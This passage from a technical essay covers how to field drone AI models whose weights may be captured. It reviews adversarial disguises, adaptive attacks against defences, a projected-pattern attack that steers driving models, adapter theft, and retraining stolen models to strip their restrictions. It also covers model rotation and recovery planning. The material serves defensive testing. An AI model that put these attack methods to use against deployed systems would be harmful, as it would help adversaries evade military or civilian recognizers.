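A remainder works like a key if having everything else is no help. To test this, the owner can set two teams to copy the same model. Both get the closest public model, the same pictures, the same number of answers from a running platform and the same amount of time. One team also gets everything outside the protected area: the exposed weights, the scrambling method, the recorded traffic, and each new version of the weights after a change of key. If the accuracy of its best copy is *E*, and that of the team without these things is *Q*, the exposed part is worth

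*E* − *Q*.

A value near zero means that the remainder protects the model as a key would. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the value was about 72 percentage points for ShadowNet, which indicates concealment, and 11.5 for TEESlice, which is much closer to zero. A clearly negative value means that the team with the exposed weights would have done better to ignore them, so the owner needs more skilled testers.

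The owner should run the test under these conditions:

1. The testers design their own attack after studying the scheme. ArrowCloak did well against ArrowMatch, an older attack, and failed against one made for it.
2. The designers say what makes the exposed part cheap to correct. If the protected area does far less work than the layer itself, the mask has a pattern, and the testers should start there.
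3. The teams use their copies to design disguises as well as to recognize objects, since a copy with mediocre accuracy may still show how to hide a vehicle.
4. The owner repeats the test after replacing the remainder, and this time gives the testers the old one. A new scramble of the same weights will fail, because the old remainder and the old exposed part together give the whole model. To pass, the owner has to change what the model has learned, and should record how long that took and what it cost.

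## Fielding a model whose disclosure can be tolerated

Kerckhoffs required a cipher system that an enemy could capture without harm to its owner. For an onboard model, this means assuming that the opponent will read the weights and fielding a model whose disclosure the owner can tolerate. The owner has to make this choice early, because it limits how capable the model can be.

### Choosing what to put on board

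| Choice | What a captor gets | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow model instead of a general one | A recognizer for a few kinds of object | More supervision, and retraining for new environments |
| A public base model with a secret adapter | One private file, and a base that anyone can download | The opponent can study the base in advance |
| Mission data loaded late | The data for one flight | Extra work at launch, and no mission if the data does not arrive |
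| The most capable model on a remote computer | Only the smaller model on board | A link that the enemy can jam |
| Scheduled replacement | A model that will soon be out of date | Training, testing and distribution, even when nothing has been lost |

Some missions need only a small model. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a demonstration by Scaleout Systems, a Swedish startup. The drone's computer ran YOLOv8 Nano, a published object detector with about 3 million weights, and Scaleout claimed it processed 30 frames a second while the drone flew at about 20 metres a second. A captor could download the same detector, so capture would disclose only what private training had added.

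The drawback of narrow models is that people have to make up for what they cannot do. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that drones using such models generally still need an operator to identify targets or retrain the model for new or complex surroundings. The Molniya at Zaporizhzhia chose its own final target, so the need for operators to identify targets may be shrinking, but a model trained on summer fields will probably still need retraining before winter.

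Loading mission data late works best if the designer keeps the data out of the weights. If the owner trains a recognizer on photographs of a particular bridge, the weights on every drone contain information about that bridge. If the recognizer instead compares the camera image with a reference picture, the crew can load the picture ten minutes before launch.

Learning in the field makes a model's disclosure harder to tolerate. Scaleout's software lets devices train locally and share the updates. In a test for the Swedish air force, Scaleout cut one computer off from the network. According to Tom's Hardware, the computer kept detecting and learning, stored its detections, and sent them with its model updates after reconnecting. Anyone who captured such a device before it reconnected could find a record of what it had seen.

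A designer can also divide the work between a large model and small ones. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a test by the American company Scout AI in which a model with more than 100 billion weights planned the mission. It delegated tasks to models with about 10 billion weights on a ground vehicle and its drones, and one of the drones destroyed an unarmed truck. At 4 bits per weight, the planner needs at least 50 GB and each smaller model about 5 GB. If the planner stays at base and finishes its work before launch, the drones do not need a link to it, and anyone who captures a drone gets only a small model and one mission's plan.

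### GovAI's forecast for drones

The owner may soon have to consider a much more capable model. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, estimates that it will be at least one to three years before most drones can carry a model as good as today's most capable systems. The estimate assumes that current hardware limits and trends in model efficiency continue. It covers only whether a drone could physically carry the model, not whether the model would react quickly enough or perform reliably in combat.

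Until then, GovAI expects armed forces to run sophisticated models on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive platforms. Fielding fewer platforms lowers the risk of disclosure, though each would carry a more valuable model. If each lost platform gives the opponent a 2% chance of getting the weights, as in the earlier example, five losses give a chance of about 10%, compared with 64% for fifty.

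Remote computing keeps the weights away from the front but depends on links that enemies can jam or exploit. *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that remote computing can be slower, less reliable and less secure. Some drones cannot use a remote model at all. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts who examined Russian V2U drones found no communication components for operator control, but enough onboard computing for AI.

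GovAI judges that general-purpose models are still too slow for many drone tasks and unproven in changing conditions. But their abilities are improving quickly. *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass a test by Andon Labs, and that it could operate a drone to watch people without help. Passing the test does not show that the model would fit on a drone or work under jamming.

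GovAI points out that the companies that make the best American models keep their weights private and may refuse to deploy them locally in combat zones because of the risk of theft. Some also restrict military uses for other reasons. In a Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms, OpenAI limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and excluded operating the swarm and selecting targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

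Open-weight models avoid the problem of theft because their developers publish the weights. GovAI says the best of them come from China and could bring unacceptable vulnerabilities. Anyone, including their developers, can also look for weaknesses in them long before the first drone flies.

### An 80 MB adapter

With a public base, the owner's private knowledge can go into an adapter. A common type is small because of its shape. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, whose public weights *W* form a table of 16.8 million numbers. The owner leaves *W* alone and trains two thin tables, *A* with 4,096 rows and 10 columns, and *B* with 10 rows and 4,096 columns. For an input *X*, the platform computes

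*XW* + (*XA*)*B*.

The two thin tables hold 81,920 numbers, about 0.5% as many as *W*. For a model of 8 billion weights, 0.5% is 40 million, and at 16 bits each they take up 80 MB. A radio link that carries 1 Mbit/s would need the following times:

| | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| The adapter | 80 MB | About 11 minutes |
| The full model at 4 bits per weight | 4 GB | Almost 9 hours |

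The factory can therefore install the base, and the crew can load the adapter shortly before launch. Different units can have different adapters, and changing one does not affect the base. A drone that writes 10 GB a second can overwrite an adapter in memory in under a hundredth of a second. In all this, an adapter resembles a key. (Some software adds *AB* to *W* when it starts, to save time later. The private knowledge is then spread over the full set of weights, and the drone has to erase all of them.)

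The resemblance ends when someone starts to study the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives two conditions for a secret that a defence relies on. The owner must be able to generate a new one efficiently after a leak, and someone who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Making a new adapter requires images and training, so an adapter barely meets the first condition. It fails the second because it affects the model's answers. A captor can show the same picture to the running drone and to the public base model, and any difference in the answers comes from the adapter.

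A missing adapter also protects less than a missing key, because a base model still works as a general model without its adapter, while an encrypted file is useless without its key. The public base also helps anyone who wants to recover the training images. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) considers an attacker who has the finished weights and knows how the owner trained them. An attacker who lacks some of the training details may have only a few likely possibilities to try, because developers tend to start from the same public models and follow published methods.

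### How the weights help someone fool the model

As the small unit with weights 2 and −1 illustrated, an opponent who has the weights can work out which changes to a target lower its score the most. If paint or netting can change each of the inputs, 3 and 4, by up to 0.6, the best disguise lowers the first to 2.4 and raises the second to 4.6. The score falls from 2 to 2 × 2.4 − 4.6 = 0.2, below the 1 needed to report a target.

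Researchers measure robustness by this worst case. If *x* is an image, *y* the right answer, *f* the model and *L* a measure of how wrong its answer is, Carlini and colleagues define it as the average over many images of

max *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*),

where *x*′ ranges over all the altered images within a set distance of *x*.

Retraining may not help much. Suppose the owner replaces the unit with one whose weights are 2.2 and −1.1. It scores 2.2 on the original inputs, but the old disguise lowers that to 2.2 × 2.4 − 1.1 × 4.6 = 0.22, so the target stays hidden. Researchers call this transfer, and it also happens with much larger models.

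*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested an attack on driving models that displays patterns on the back of a car in front of the victim. In simulation, the researchers steered the victim to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 routes. The attack worked equally often against two different driving models. A filter meant to smooth out such patterns reduced successes on short routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14, but in four of the five failed attacks the victim still followed at least 98% of the attacker's route.

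They then used patterns made with one set of weights against models with different weights and a partly different architecture. One such model followed the attacker's whole route in all four tests. A version with further training followed between 79% and 100% of it. The attack also steered a small model car indoors. Heavy rain and a low sun defeated it in some simulations, so a pattern that works on a computer still needs testing outdoors.

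### Testing against someone who knows the defence

In adversarial machine learning, the study of how people attack AI models, the counterpart of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and has adapted the attack to it. Carlini and colleagues derive this rule from Kerckhoffs and consider tests against attackers who do not know the defence "of very limited utility". In a white-box test, the attacker also has the model's weights, as someone who captured the hardware would.

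The rule comes from experience. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that researchers soon broke many defences that hid the information attackers use to find the most damaging change. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) mentions another study in which researchers broke 13 defences, each with an attack made for it.

*TransferBreaker* (2026), an October paper on speech recognition, shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. Attacks designed on a public base model often work on versions that companies have trained further, and the paper's method aims to prevent this. Against attacks made on the base model, the word error rate (roughly the share of words the system gets wrong) was 27.8% with the method and 42.8% with a standard defence. Against adaptive attacks, the rates were 43.1% and 45.0%, so most of the advantage disappeared. The paper calls white-box robustness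 an open challenge.

Other recent results also depend heavily on the test:

- *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (2025) reports that its defence raised accuracy under a strong white-box attack by about 37% on small pictures in ten classes, but by only 4% on a harder set. A buyer should ask for results on the actual targets.
- *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) reports high accuracy even when the attacker has all the models involved. The claim covers existing attacks, so it does not rule out one designed for this defence.
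- *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) deals with attempts to reconstruct training data. The designers of one defence had tested several changes to the attack separately, and so missed that two of them worked much better together.

Adversarial training, which adds deceptive examples to the training set, has held up better than most defences. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that it cut the success rate of the strongest attack made without the model's weights from 79.04% to 16.06%. This helps against an opponent who has captured nothing, but adversarial training gives less protection against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the weights. Shan and colleagues also note that it takes a lot of computing and makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

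### Defences with a secret key

Researchers have tried to give defences a secret that works something like a cipher key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) transforms the input in a secret way and assumes that the attacker knows everything else. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) raises an alarm when an input produces unusual values inside the network, and the key determines which values it checks and how. If an attacker works out the key, the owner changes it.

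A drone has to use such a key on every frame, so a captor who can read the memory gets the key along with the weights. Changing the key on the other drones helps only if attacks made for the old key stop working.

*Authority Backdoor* (2025) locks the model itself, so that it gives useful answers only if each picture contains a secret pattern, which serves as the key. An adaptive attack reconstructed a working pattern and restored accuracy to over 90%. After the researchers trained the model with heavy noise, accuracy under the attack reached only about 15%. The lock might protect stolen weights, but a drone would need the pattern on board to use its own model.

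A defence with no secret fares worse. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tested a fixed, public way of altering images to confuse someone measuring a chip's power use. When the attacker retrained on images altered the same way, one attack model's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. Applying Kerckhoffs's principle, the researchers call their own defence obfuscation.

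### Giving each platform or each month a different model

Another possibility is to make the models differ, so that a disguise designed with one does not work on the next. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (2021), researchers developed attacks on one copy of a traffic-sign recognizer and tried them on another. On the second copy, 6.5% of the attacks worked if the owner had trained the copies separately, compared with 0.5% if the owner had rewritten some of the weights to make the copies differ.

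The figures are encouraging for a fleet that loses one drone. An opponent with several wrecks can look for a disguise that works on all the captured copies, and it will then be more likely to work on the next. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, tested this with successive versions of one model. Their method is as follows:

1. Add synthetic images unrelated to the task to the training data, and train a model from scratch.
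2. Repeat this with different synthetic images until there are 50 candidates.
3. Attack each candidate using the weights of every version already lost, and field the one that resists best.

For small photographs in ten classes, attacks made with one version worked on another 19% of the time on average. When the attacker had the first seven versions, 75.2% of the attacks worked on the eighth. A filter that screens for inputs designed with earlier versions cut this to 22.5%. If an owner replaced the model every month and lost each version to an opponent, the opponent would have a good chance of fooling the eighth month's model on its first day, unless the drones also carried such a filter.

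Shan and colleagues earlier built a similar system, Neo, that combines new versions with such a filter. It survived 7 to 10 thefts before attacks began to succeed too often, while existing methods did not survive even one. Adaptive attacks typically reduced the number of thefts Neo survived by less than one. But Neo was designed for servers. Its design assumes that the attacker can send only a limited number of queries to the new version and cannot easily get a similar model elsewhere. A captured drone that is still running violates the first assumption, and a public base model may violate the second.

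### Should an owner accept the loss of a highly capable model?

There is a strong case for accepting disclosure of a narrow recognizer on a cheap drone. The owner will probably lose control of the model at some point anyway, and can spend what protection would have cost on better testing and more frequent replacement. A drone designed to tolerate disclosure also doesn't depend on an eraser working in a wreck.

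A highly capable general model is different because its uses go far beyond the drone. A tank recognizer helps whoever copies it recognize and hide tanks, but a general model may help them write software, analyse intelligence or plan operations, and they can retrain it to remove the developer's restrictions. Changing targets or routes does not prevent any of this.

By the time a model fits on a drone, it may no longer be so special. If GovAI's estimate is right, a drone in one to three years could carry a model as capable as today's best, but the best models of that time would be in data centres. Open-weight models may also have caught up by then. GovAI also warns that if American models are kept off drones, the US military might have to choose between Chinese models and less capable American ones.

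Whether losing the model is tolerable depends on what the opponent can download on the day of the capture. The owner can compare the onboard model with the best open-weight model of that day, on general tasks as well as the mission. If the two are about equally good, the loss is probably tolerable. If the onboard model is clearly better at something dangerous, it belongs on a remote computer, and the drone should carry a smaller model. The comparison should also cover anyone the captor might give a copy to.

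### The day after disclosure

An owner who accepts that a model may be disclosed needs to have its replacement ready beforehand. Ding and colleagues recommend training several versions in advance, because it is risky either to leave a disclosed model in service or to take the system offline while a new one trains. The spares should stay off the platforms, or one capture could disclose them all.

The plan below assumes that the opponent has the adapter and the base. The times for collecting data, training and testing are rough estimates for a model of 8 billion weights.

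| What to do | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Revoke the lost platform's keys | Minutes |
| Change routes and approach directions, and warn anyone whom the training images might identify | Hours |
| Retire the disclosed adapter and load a spare | About 11 minutes per drone at 1 Mbit/s |
| Test the spare against disguises designed with the old weights | A day on a computer if done before the loss, a week or more outdoors |
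| Train a new adapter on new images | Days for training, often weeks for the images |
| Move to a different base model | Weeks if a suitable public one exists, many months if the owner has to train it |

Loading a fleet of 200 drones over ten links, with each link serving 20 drones, takes about three and a half hours for the adapter and more than seven days for the full model. It is quicker to bring the drones in, because a cable that carries 100 MB a second copies the full model in 40 seconds.

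Small models are much faster to retrain. In Ding and colleagues' tests, one pass through the ten-class training set took 35 seconds on a single graphics card. If each version needs 100 passes, training one would take about an hour and training all 50 candidates about two days. For a real recognizer, finding and labelling new images is likely to take longer than the training.

Before relying on a spare, the owner should measure how many of the old attacks still work on it:

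transfer rate = attacks that fool both versions / attacks that fool the old version.

If 100 disguises hide a vehicle from the old model and 60 of them also hide it from the spare, the rate is 60% and replacing the model has achieved little. The owner could try another spare or change the base. Combining two models or adding a different sensor, such as a thermal camera, may also help, but the testers then need to attack the combination.

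Owners will face pressure to skip these tests. *AI Under Fire*, a page by Latent AI, which sells software for onboard models, quotes a US procurement criterion from early 2026 that new models be deployable within 30 days of public release. Steckler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using AI. An owner can field replacements quickly and still test them by testing the spares before they are needed. Only the newest disguises then have to be checked after a loss.

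Some losses will go unnoticed, and only scheduled replacement helps with those. If an undetected capture is equally likely on any day of a 60-day schedule, the opponent has the current weights for 30 days on average. Drones stored far away may miss a replacement, so each adapter should also carry an expiry date that the launch equipment checks. Otherwise a crew might fly the old model months later, against an opponent who has had time to prepare for it.
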